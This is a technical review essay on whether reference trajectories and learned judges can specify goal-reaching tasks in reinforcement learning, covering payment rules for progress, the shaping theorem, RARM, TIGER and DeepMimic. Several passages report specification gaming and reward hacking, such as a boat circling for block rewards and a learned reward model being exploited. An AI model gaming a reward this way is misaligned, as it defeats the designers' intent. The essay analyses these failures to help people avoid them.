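# Whether reference trajectories and learned judges can specify goal-reaching tasks in reinforcement learning

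## Goals, rewards, reference trajectories and judges

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A person has to decide what earns reward, and how much. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A task such as taking a letter from a desk and locking it in a cabinet has no score, and its designer may find it far easier to recognise success than to write a formula for it. The designer may then use a reference trajectory, a recording of a successful run, or a learned judge, a trained model that scores what the agent does. Both supply numbers to train on. It is much less clear whether they define the task or only make it easier to learn a task defined by something else.

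### The basic terms

The state at each moment is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. For a robot handling a letter, the state includes the positions of its arm and the letter, and whether the drawer is open, closed or locked. The robot takes an action, such as turning its wrist, and a new state follows. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns each action a probability in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run.

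A reward function attaches a number to each step. What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards along the whole trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return, and the same reward on the fiftieth step adds less than 0.006. With γ = 1 and a single reward for locking the letter away, a robot that finishes in a minute gets the same return as one that travels around the building first. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, so the reward function, the discount and the environment determine which behaviour is optimal.

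### Why goals are hard to reward

An agent accomplishes a goal-reaching task by bringing about a certain condition rather than accumulating a quantity. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) represents the condition as a function that equals 1 in states where it holds and 0 elsewhere. The natural reward is positive when the condition holds and otherwise zero or a small penalty per step. This reward describes the task well, but it is sparse, meaning that the agent hardly ever sees it change.

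Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 on every step until the row matches a target row. Forty bits allow about a trillion different rows. An agent that has never hit the target has received only −1, so nothing in its experience favours one flip over another. DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, solved the problem only for rows of up to 13 bits. Andrychowicz and colleagues propose storing each failed run a second time as if the state it ended in had been the goal, so that the agent can learn from the run how to reach that state. With this addition, DQN solved the problem for rows of up to 50 bits. The criterion for reaching the original goal did not change, so learning can be made easier without redefining success.

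Small changes to a sparse reward can also greatly affect how long learning takes. Compare a goal reward (+1 at the goal, 0 on the way) with a step penalty (−1 per step until the goal). In a deterministic world, both make the shortest route optimal. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) recounts a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning, which estimates the return for every action in every state. If all the estimates start at zero, learning time under the goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states, because the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal. Under the step penalty, actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, so it tries something new, and learning time grows only with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Even that would be too slow for the bit-flipping task, which has a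 trillion states.

Designers usually respond by writing a dense reward, which also credits intermediate steps toward the goal, but such rewards are easy to get wrong. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects cases, including two that have become standard. In a boat race, the designers made a mistake in the intermediate rewards. They added rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In a Lego task, the designers misdescribed the outcome itself. The robot was supposed to put a red brick on a blue one, but the reward measured the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the robot flipped the red brick over.

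*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to think this is not due to carelessness. In the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, wrote rewards for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should go hungry for as few steps as possible. The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Yet 53% of the participants wrote rewards whose optimal policy failed in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 0.3 per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the optimal agent stayed at the water and drank forever.

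Booth and colleagues trace such errors to people's habit of ranking states by how good they look, even though the agent adds up the rewards. Their task is to accumulate steps without hunger, not to reach a goal, but the error carries over to goal-reaching tasks. If an intermediate state is rewarded at every step, an agent may collect more reward by staying there than by reaching the goal. Almost all participants (97%) added rewards for intermediate conditions, although every available algorithm could have learned from the count of steps without hunger alone.

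### Specifying and guiding

These failures arise because a reward function both specifies the task, by determining which behaviour counts as best, and guides the agent, by making that behaviour easier to learn. Booth and colleagues call a reward that has to do both "overloaded".

Experiments show that a reward function, even a dense one, can specify a task correctly and still make it slow to learn. Sowerby and colleagues generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava pit, and found some 5,000 under which the intended policy was optimal. These 5,000 were equivalent as specifications, but Q-learning reached the intended policy much faster with some than with others. In a corridor of 60 states, they also tried rewarding the agent at subgoals. A constant reward at every subgoal left the intended policy optimal but made learning slower than having no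 subgoal rewards. Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal led to much faster learning than constant ones.

How well a reward guides learning also depends on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues gave two common algorithms a reward function that had the right optimum in the easier layouts of their grid. Over training, DDQN averaged about 232,000 on the true measure of success and A2C averaged 107. Thirty further trials confirmed that the gap was not due to chance. The effect may differ in size outside this one toy world, but an agent's failure to learn from a reward is weak evidence that the reward describes the wrong task.

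Yu, Wu and Ke (2025), in *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, use separate functions to define the task and to guide training. Pass-fail tests evaluate a whole trajectory and return 0 or 1, and a policy succeeds when its trajectories pass all of them. Indicative tests return ordinary measurements, which a network learns to combine into a single score for training. On a standard set of simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat hand-written rewards. Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires the learned score to rank trajectories by their distance from success. They estimate that distance with a heuristic, so the guidance is approximate, although the pass-fail tests still define the task exactly.

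The distinction affects how to interpret much of the evidence about references and judges. Researchers often use a reference or a judge to reward an agent, and also reward it for a checked outcome, either at the same time or in later training. When such an agent succeeds, the reference or judge may well have helped, but the outcome check alone could have specified the task.

Two tests show whether a score really specifies a task. Is the best-scoring behaviour the intended one? And does that remain true once training pushes a policy hard towards a high score? In strict logic the extra question about training is redundant, since a score that put the intended behaviour above every possible alternative would have nothing to fear from more training. Nobody can survey every possible alternative, though. Designers check a score against the behaviours they have recorded or thought of, and training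 turns up others. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer algorithm misses, so that the poorer one ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Good behaviour from a weak learner thus says little about the score. (For some tasks, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves, no reward of the usual step-by-step kind gets the best behaviour right in the first place.)

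### Imitation, learned judges and verifiable outcomes

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions or visited states, without a designed reward. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys the main forms. Behaviour cloning treats the demonstration as a set of examples, each pairing a state with the right action. It is simple but fragile, because one mistake can carry the agent into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy. Adversarial imitation trains the agent to approximately match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which is the joint frequency of states and actions. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward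 function behind the demonstration, but Burnwal and colleagues note that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Some imitation methods need the demonstrator's actions, while others need only the states, such as those shown in a video. Several of the latter match only the state distribution, which is how often a policy visits each state.

A learned judge scores states, trajectories or answers, and its score serves as the reward. The most familiar example is the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is widely used to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs, and the reward model learns to give the preferred output a higher score. The language model then trains to raise that score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its initial version.

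The idea of specifying a task entirely through a learned reward model goes back at least to 2018, when Leike, Krueger and colleagues set it out as a research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward model learns from a user's feedback what to achieve, while an agent simultaneously learns by reinforcement how to achieve it. The user only has to evaluate outcomes, so she doesn't need to know how to do the task or which of the agent's many actions produced the result. The programme assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues concede that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the bare answer may be as hard as finding it, and suggest asking for an explanation as well. For outcomes too complex for a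 person to evaluate unaided, they propose applying the method recursively, so that agents already trained this way help the user evaluate the next agent.

They also argue that the right reward function exists if acceptable behaviour is possible. This is only weakly reassuring, because a model may not learn that function however much feedback it gets, and they say that success is not guaranteed.

A judge, like a hand-written reward, has to describe the task and help the policy learn it. People usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy is a poor guide to how fast a policy will learn. A judge may rank every pair correctly but give almost the same score to all the answers that the policy currently tends to produce, which leaves little signal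 for training. They prove that the minimum time needed for a fixed gain in reward grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slow even when training with a very inaccurate one is fast. In their experiments, with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a stand-in reward model sometimes gave better results than the reward they treated as the truth. Low accuracy can still lead to reward hacking, in which the policy gains a high reward without doing the task that the reward was meant to describe.

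A verifiable outcome is a result that a program, a rule or a measurement can check without a judge's opinion. Board games have one, since the rules determine who has won. So do the robot tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, where the arm succeeds if the object lies within a fixed distance of a target point. An outcome can be verifiable and still specify the wrong task, as the height of the red brick's bottom face did. But it provides a fixed criterion that does not depend on how a trained model generalizes to new cases.

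### The letter and the cabinet

Suppose a robot must take a letter from a desk and lock it in a cabinet. Someone has recorded a successful run, kept five states from it as reference states, and given each a number for how far the task has progressed.

| Reference state | Situation | Progress value |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | Start | 0 |
| r1 | Letter in hand | 0.25 |
| r2 | At the cabinet | 0.5 |
| r3 | Letter in the closed drawer | 0.75 |
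| r4 | Drawer locked | 1 |

The values record the order of the stages, but their even spacing does not mean that crossing the room is as hard, or takes as long, as turning the key. The reference contains only states, not the arm's movements between them. A judge for the same task could be a model that uses camera footage to score the robot's performance from 0 to 1. A verifiable outcome would need something like a tag on the letter, a reader in the drawer and a contact in the lock.

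Suppose that the designer has no such sensors. She has a reference (the five states and their values), a judge, or both, and uses them to build the score on which the robot will train. She intends any behaviour that ends with this letter in this cabinet and the drawer locked. The question is whether a reference, a judge or both fix the task. They do if the policies with the highest score leave the letter locked in the cabinet, and if this still holds when training has pushed the robot as far towards a high score as it can go.

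## Turning progress along a reference trajectory into a reward

After assigning progress values to a list of reference states, the designer must still decide how to turn those values into rewards. In the letter robot's table, holding the letter has a value of 0.25 and locking the drawer has a value of 1, but the designer has to choose what reward the robot receives when it moves from one row to another. Depending on that choice, the robot may get the most reward by locking the letter away or by carrying it around the office all day.

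### Four payment rules

Let pₜ be the progress value of the robot's state after step t, with p₀ = 0 at the start. Assume for now that the robot is always in one of the five reference states, so that anyone can read pₜ off the table. The designer could choose any of these rules:

- The value rule pays pₜ at every step.
- The increase rule pays pₜ − pₜ₋₁ when progress rises, and nothing otherwise.
- The signed-difference rule always pays pₜ − pₜ₋₁, so a fall costs as much as the same rise earned.
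- The new-maximum rule pays 1 when pₜ is higher than at any earlier moment of the run, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the robot can take three paths. On path A, it follows the reference through r1, r2, r3 and r4, then stops. On path B, it picks up the letter, then walks back and forth between r1 and r2 for ten steps without opening the drawer. On path C, it uses a shortcut that is missing from the recording. A mail slot beside the desk leads to a chute, which drops the letter into the drawer and trips the lock, so the robot goes straight from r1 to r4. The designer would accept A or C. The undiscounted totals are as follows.

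| Rule | Path A (follows the reference) | Path B (never finishes) | Path C (mail slot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Increase | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Signed difference | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| New maximum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Under the value rule, the robot earns the most by never finishing. Path A earns 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.5 and then the run ends, while path B keeps earning 0.25 and 0.5 in turn. The participant in Booth and colleagues' study whose agent drank forever made the same mistake. The failure depends on the run ending at success. If every run lasted ten steps and the robot kept earning 1 per step beside the locked drawer, A would earn 8.5, C 9.25 and B still 3.75, which is a sensible order. So whether the value rule works depends on how long the runs last and what happens after success, and neither has anything to do with the letter.

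The increase rule gives no reward for standing still, but it rewards the same advance repeatedly. The agent gets another 0.25 each time it returns from r1 to r2 and no penalty for moving back, so its total reward can grow without limit as the run gets longer.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they tried to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and drive it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they describe rewarding the agent for driving towards the goal without punishing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away.

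Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of states where every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If each step forward also gives a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together give a net reward of 1. An agent with unlimited time can then collect more reward by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back brings the round trip's total to −2, the same as without the bonus.

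This signed-difference rule is the only one in the table that scores both successful paths equally and above the failure.

The new-maximum rule also stops loops from earning repeated reward, since a robot can't set the same maximum twice. But it rewards every new maximum equally, however large the advance. Path C sets two new maxima, 0.25 and 1, and path B also sets two, 0.25 and 0.5. Locking the letter away through the mail slot therefore earns the same as never locking it away, and retracing the reference earns twice as much as either. A finer reference makes this worse. With a hundred evenly spaced reference states, a robot that passes through all of them earns 100. The robot that never finishes earns 50 on its first trip to the cabinet, while the one that uses the mail slot earns only 26, with 25 for picking up the letter and 1 for everything after it. Rewarding each new maximum by the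 size of its advance over the old one, instead of a flat 1, would avoid this. The totals for A, B and C would then be 1, 0.5 and 1, the same as under signed differences.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, explain why signed differences behave so well. They assume that a task already has a reward function R, and ask which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policies are best. Adding rewards in this way is called shaping. Their answer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays

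F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. With γ = 1 and the progress value as the potential, F is the signed-difference rule. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with what it calls direct reward shaping, which pays the current value of Φ at each step, as the value rule does.

The theorem says that a policy is optimal under R + F if and only if it is optimal under R. The proof is short. Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

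[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every other potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way. If G is the return under R alone, what remains is

return under R + F = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) lowers the return of every policy equally. If γᴺΦ(s_N) is zero, this is the only change to the policies' expected returns, so their ranking stays the same. This holds from any starting state and for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy under R + F is also nearly optimal under R.

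The theorem's conditions remove the term γᴺΦ(s_N). The term shrinks to zero when γ is below 1, the potential is bounded, and the run never ends. For γ = 1, Klassen explains that Ng and colleagues assume every policy eventually reaches a final state, which the agent can't leave and where it earns no further reward. The potential of that state must be zero.

Even with discounting, shaping can make an agent prefer a worse outcome if runs end in states with nonzero potential. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives the example of an agent that can end its run in either of two states, one worth 100 and the other worth nothing. If the valuable state has a potential of 10 and the worthless one a potential of 1,000, the shaped rewards for entering them are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the worthless state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ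 fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends. If a run ends at a time limit, the agent's final state needs a potential of zero in that run, though it can keep its usual potential in runs that continue past it.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, which *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) states precisely. If F does not have the potential form, then there are some dynamics and some reward function R for which no policy optimal under R + F is optimal under R. Under the increase rule, for example, a round trip between r1 and r2 earns a net positive reward, so if the reward for finishing is small enough, more round trips yield a higher return.

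*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) qualifies the converse by noting that the potential form is necessary only if the guarantee must hold without further assumptions about the dynamics or rewards. A reward of another form may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer would have to show that it is.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds however wrong the potential is, and even if the potential changes during training. If some other reward defined the task, the letter robot's designer could assign progress values at random and the same policies would still be optimal, though the robot would learn them more slowly.

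A good potential, however, can help a great deal. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the return an optimal policy would collect from that state onward. With that potential, the action with the best immediate shaped reward is also the best in the long run, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Progress values are a rough substitute for this ideal potential. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a grid had to visit four numbered flags in order and then the goal, and the potential estimated the remaining steps from the number of flags already collected. The flags served a role close to that of four intermediate states in a reference trajectory.

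Shaping only guides the agent, because a potential acts like an initial guess that experience then corrects. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* compares two Q-learning agents. One receives F and starts with all its estimates at zero. The other doesn't receive F but starts its estimate for every action in state s at Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents correct their estimates by the same amount, so the difference between the estimates for any two actions in a state is the same for both agents. If they choose actions by those differences, they behave identically.

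### What signed differences specify alone

The letter robot's designer has only the reference and no reward R to add F to. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal under R, so by the theorem every policy is also optimal under F.

In the letter example, if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run stops, path A earns 0.25 three times and loses 0.75 on its last step, for a total of 0. The totals for B and C are also 0, so the reward no longer favours locking the letter away over wandering around the office.

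The table gave 1, 0.5 and 1 because it left the final state's value in place, which breaks the theorem's condition. The designer can do this deliberately, and the reward then ranks policies by γᴺΦ(s_N), the value of the state in which they finish, discounted for lateness if γ is below 1. The values in between cancel. Signed progress alone therefore either doesn't rank policies at all or rewards the final state, with that reward spread over the run. The final-state reward is right only if something can detect at the end that the letter is in the drawer and the drawer is locked, and the designer turned to a reference because she had no sensors for that.

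The values of unfinished states can also distort the ranking when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot has put the letter in the closed drawer, which is worth 0.75, and its attempts to lock the drawer succeed 70% of the time. When they fail, the drawer springs open and the letter ends up back on the desk, which is worth 0. Trying to lock the drawer is then worth 0.7 on average, while leaving it unlocked is worth 0.75 for certain, so the best policy under this reward leaves it unlocked. The designer chose 0.75 only to rank this stage between r2 and r4, but using it as a reward also means that trying the lock is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time.

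### Progress from video

So far the robot's state has matched the reference exactly. A real robot has camera images, and a system must work out which part of the reference they correspond to. *RARM* (Reference-Anchored Reward Model; Yang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that does this from one successful demonstration.

Its core is a comparator, a neural network that takes two five-frame video clips and scores how well they match. Yang and colleagues trained it on ordinary footage of people, animals and vehicles, with no robot data. It learned to give high scores to pairs of clips from the same stretch of a video, and low scores when one clip came from another stretch, another video, or the same stretch played backwards. Without the reversed clips, the comparator could easily confuse opening a drawer with closing it, since the two can contain the same frames.

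To set up a task, RARM cuts the demonstration into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value between 0 and 1 according to its position in time. While the robot practises, RARM compares the robot's latest clip with every clip of the demonstration and takes the best match, so the robot can pause or repeat a failed grasp without having to keep pace with the demonstration.

The best match may still be a poor one, so RARM also applies a confidence gate. Each reference clip has its own threshold, equal to its highest score against the clips of its own demonstration, minus 0.5. Yang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each clip because distinctive movements score higher against all clips than uneventful ones do. If the match falls below the threshold, the progress estimate doesn't change. If it passes and lies further along than any earlier match, the estimate increases and the robot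 receives a reward of 1.

This is the new-maximum rule with a gate that has to block false matches. A false match far along the reference rewards the robot for progress it hasn't made. It also raises the maximum, so the robot gets no reward for real progress until it passes that point.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the gate with one successful and one failed attempt at folding a shirt. They applied the new-maximum rule to the progress estimates of several models and compared the totals. With RARM, the failed attempt earned 0.50 times as much as the successful one. With four other models, it earned between 0.82 and 0.97 times as much. When they removed RARM's gate, it earned about 1.89 times as much. A single pair of attempts can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that the rule offers little protection when the matching is unreliable.

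Yang and colleagues trained agents from scratch on nine simulated robot-arm tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it, with a million steps and five repetitions for each. RARM had the best overall success rates among the reward models they tried. A variant that rewarded the robot for its similarity to the best-matching clip, whether or not the robot had advanced, did worse. On the two tasks where they tested changes to the system, one long and one short, performance fell when they removed the gate. It also fell when they made the gate too strict, because the robot then received hardly any reward. Removing the part of the network that compares the two clips in detail, or the part that tracks the order of the frames, lowered performance too.

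In all nine simulated tasks, though, every agent also received the task's own success signal. For RARM, this was a reward of 5 for success and a penalty of 0.5 per step, added to a scaled version of the progress reward. The results are therefore good evidence about guiding an agent but weak evidence about specifying its task. If we add the same amounts to the letter example, with the progress reward at full weight, path A earns 7, path C earns 6 and path B earns −3. The robot that never finishes used to tie with the mail slot and now scores far below it. Retracing the reference still beats the shortcut, and would continue to unless the designer cut the weight of the progress reward below one half.

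A side experiment supports the same conclusion. For one simulated task, Yang and colleagues replaced the recorded demonstration with a clip from a video generator given only a picture of the starting scene and a written instruction. The agents learned about as well as they did with a real demonstration. A reference with invented details can guide a robot roughly in the right direction when another signal registers success.

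The experiments with a physical robot come closer to testing whether a reference can specify a task. Yang and colleagues started from π₀, a general-purpose robot policy trained by imitation. They left π₀ unchanged and used reinforcement learning only to adjust the random input from which it generates movements. After 90 practice runs on each task, they counted successes in 30 trials.

| Task | π₀ alone | Trained on success or failure | Trained on RoboMeter | Trained on RARM |
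|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Take an eraser from a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object from arm to arm | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RoboMeter is a learned judge that estimates progress without a reference. On the hand-over task, it did worse than the success signal alone, so a dense reward can be worse than a sparse one when its estimates are poor. RARM's lead was largest on the shirt-folding task, where complete folds were so rare that the robot learned very little from the success signal.

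In these runs, RARM's reward replaced the usual penalty of 1 per step. A human operator recorded success or failure after each run, and Yang and colleagues don't make clear whether training also used that record. Even if it didn't, 90 runs with a frozen base policy were a weak test of the reward, because the robot could choose only among movements that π₀ already tended to produce and had little time to find a loophole. The results suggest that, over a narrow range of behaviour, more reward from RARM usually meant better folding, but they are little evidence of how well the reward would work for a robot free to search much more widely.

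RARM tolerates some departure from the demonstration. Yang and colleagues pushed the arm off course mid-run in a set of long simulated tasks. Success fell from about 96% without a push to 79% after a 10-centimetre push and 48% after a 20-centimetre push, where the next best model managed 24%. These pushes test recovery towards the demonstrated route. Yang and colleagues describe coverage of distinct solution strategies as an open direction, and the mail slot is one such strategy. They also expect trouble with repetitive tasks, where the same scene appears at several levels of progress, and with details that a camera hardly shows. A closed drawer and a locked drawer, for example, may look identical on video. In the letter example, the lock is the difference between r3, where the task is unfinished, and r4, where it is finished.

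### Signed progress towards a moving target

*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, October 2026) presents TIGER, a method that uses signed differences as a reward and leaves a separate reward to define the task. TIGER trains an imitation policy on a set of demonstrations rather than comparing the robot with one recorded run. Every ten steps, this policy predicts the position and orientation the robot's hand should have ten steps later, and the prediction becomes the target. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, controls the robot.

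The measure of progress, m, is 1 when the hand is exactly at the target and falls towards 0 as its distance or angle from the target grows. The robot's reward at each step is m(t+1) − m(t). Moving towards the target therefore gives a positive reward, moving back gives an equal negative reward, and hovering nearby gives no reward.

Within each stretch of ten steps, the differences cancel as in the shaping theorem, leaving the final value of m minus the initial one, but they don't cancel over the whole run. When a new target replaces the old one, m drops because the hand is now further from where it should be, and the algorithm doesn't subtract this drop from the reward. The robot can therefore gain reward in each new stretch, much as under the increase rule, and if its targets led it in a circle, it could gain reward on every lap. The theorem allows potentials that change over time, but to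 inherit its guarantee the scheme would have to subtract the drop and also respect the discount and the condition on final states.

Asayesh and colleagues limit this problem by scaling the rewards so that the reward for success is about 1.5 times the most a failed run could earn from guidance. When they loosened the scaling enough for guidance to outweigh success, performance on two simulated tasks was slightly worse.

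Because the success reward defines the task, the robot can do better than its reference. In a simulated task where a humanoid robot had to fit a cylinder into a shape sorter, the imitation policy succeeded 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same algorithm reached 78% without TIGER and 93% with it. In another task, a physical robot arm had to insert an object into a slot on a disk, and an infrared sensor on the device detected when the object was fully in the slot. The demonstrations showed only stationary disks, but the disk was turning in the final test. The imitation policy succeeded in 10% of attempts and the policy trained with TIGER in 90%. The best competing run reached 77.5%, but the gap between 77.5% and 90% is uncertain because each method had only two training runs.

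In another task, the physical robot had to open the second drawer in a stack. Opening a neighbouring drawer can take almost the same hand movement, and so earn much of the same guidance reward. But it earned no success reward, because that depended on a separate camera view showing that the target drawer, marked with red tape, was fully open.

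## How rewarding progress differs from imitation

Whether a progress reward is just a form of imitation depends on what "imitation" means and on how the designer rewards progress. RARM and TIGER both start from demonstrations, and TIGER also trains an imitation policy to set its targets, so a sceptic could say that rewarding progress is just imitation. If the sceptic were right, a progress reward could never specify more than "do what the demonstrator did", and using the mail slot would always count as a mistake.

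### Three kinds of imitation

Behaviour cloning copies actions by looking for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most likely. It does this by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all the recorded pairs of state and action. With enough data, the policy that maximises this sum chooses each action as often as the demonstrator did in that state. The agent doesn't have to act in the environment during training.

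Adversarial imitation instead trains the agent until its state distribution matches the demonstrator's. If the person who recorded the letter run stood at the cabinet for twenty seconds looking for the key, an agent that matches perfectly will stand there just as long. The distribution also omits the order of events, unless the state includes speed or the method compares pairs of successive states.

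Inverse reinforcement learning trains a policy on a reward inferred from the demonstrations, so the best policy may look nothing like the demonstrator's. If the learner infers that the demonstrator wanted the letter locked away quickly, the best policy uses the mail slot. But the same recording fits the goal "carry a letter across the office and then turn a key", so the learner needs another assumption to choose between the two goals.

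| Method | What it needs | Best-scoring behaviour | Can it beat the demonstrator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | States and actions | The demonstrator's choices | Not by design |
| Matching the state distribution | States, sometimes actions, and practice | The demonstrator's visit frequencies | Not by design |
| Inferring a reward | Demonstrations, practice and an assumption about possible rewards | Whatever the inferred reward ranks highest | Yes, if the inferred reward is right |
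| Progress reward | States in order, a way to match new states to them, and practice | Depends on the payment rule | Yes, under some payment rules |

### Does the best policy retrace the reference?

The sceptic's argument has two premises: that the reference supplies all the information in the reward, and that the behaviour with the highest reward retraces the reference. The first premise is not enough on its own, because inverse reinforcement learning also draws on demonstrations and its best policy can still depart from them. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, which is true of only some rewards.

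Frame-by-frame tracking compares the agent at each moment with the recording at the same moment, so the agent earns the most reward by reproducing the recording. Suppose the recorded letter run lasts sixty seconds. A robot that uses the mail slot after ten seconds spends the other fifty away from the recorded position and loses reward for all of them. Rewarding each checkpoint, as the new-maximum rule does, also favors following the recorded route but lets the robot go at its own pace. The robot still loses the reward for every checkpoint it skips.

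The premise fails when only the end of the path counts. Without discounting, signed differences that keep the final state's value gave the reference path and the path through the mail slot a total of 1 each. With potential-based differences and a discount of 0.9, the four-move reference path earns 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the two-move path through the mail slot earns 0.9², or 0.81. The best policy now leaves the reference path because that path is slower. It still depends on the reference in that the robot has to finish in a state that the system matches to r4.

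### Tracking a recording frame by frame

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), the best-known example of tracking, trained simulated characters to kick, flip and throw from short motion-capture clips. The imitation reward compares the character's pose, joint speeds, hand and foot positions and centre of mass with the same frame of the clip. The score for each comparison is 1 for an exact match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. In some experiments the character also had to hit a randomly placed target, and the total reward gave a weight of 0.7 to imitation and 0.3 to hitting the target. Peng and colleagues then removed each reward in turn and ran 100 trials with each policy.

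| Task | Both rewards | Imitation reward only | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a target | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Throw a ball at a target | 75% | 5% | 93% |

A character trained only to imitate mostly missed the target, since a clip of a kick contains no information about where the next target will be. In the throwing task, the character trained without the clip succeeded 93% of the time, but it learned to run to the target with the ball instead of throwing it. Adding the clip lowered success to 75%. That is a loss if the task was only to make the ball touch the target, but if the task was to throw the ball, the clip supplied a requirement that the task reward had left out. A reference can therefore specify how to do something even where it fails to specify the goal.

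Rewarding a character for tracking a clip didn't always specify even the recorded skill. In the full method, each practice run started from a random frame of the clip, and the backflip policy earned 0.79 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When every run started from the same fixed state, the policy still earned 0.73, but the character made a small backward hop and stayed upright instead of flipping. Peng and colleagues also ended a run whenever the head or torso touched the ground, partly because characters could otherwise fall over and mime the motion while lying there. This rule therefore helped define the skill, along with the tracking reward.

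Later work on humanoid robots kept the clips but tried to make the robots less dependent on them. *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework* (Wang, Mungai and colleagues, 2026) describes several approaches. Some groups extended tracking to large motion collections. Others used a tracking policy to teach a second policy that runs without a clip, or replaced tracking with adversarial matching of motion distributions.

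Wang and colleagues train one policy on two kinds of practice run. In the first, the robot earns a tracking reward for following a clip it can't see, and receives only a goal position taken from that clip. In the second, there is no clip, and the robot earns reward for approaching and reaching a random goal position. Training begins mostly with imitation and shifts towards random goals as the robot improves. Each skill uses a single clip, plus its mirror image for the two skills that involve walking. The table gives success rates for starts from positions and angles well away from the usual ones.

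| Training | Walk and jump onto a box | Walk and climb onto a box | Climb down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking with the clip as input (ZEST) | 17% | 57% | 90% |
| Hand-written task rewards, no clip | 54% | 53% | 91% |
| Wang and colleagues, imitation runs only | 27% | 53% | 70% |
| Wang and colleagues, random-goal runs only | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Wang and colleagues, both | 62% | 76% | 98% |

In ZEST, an earlier tracking system, the reward is highest when the robot matches the reference. When the robot started closer to the box than in the reference clip, it often tried to jump backwards to realign with it and lost its balance. From the usual starting positions, ZEST succeeded in at least 90% of trials on every skill.

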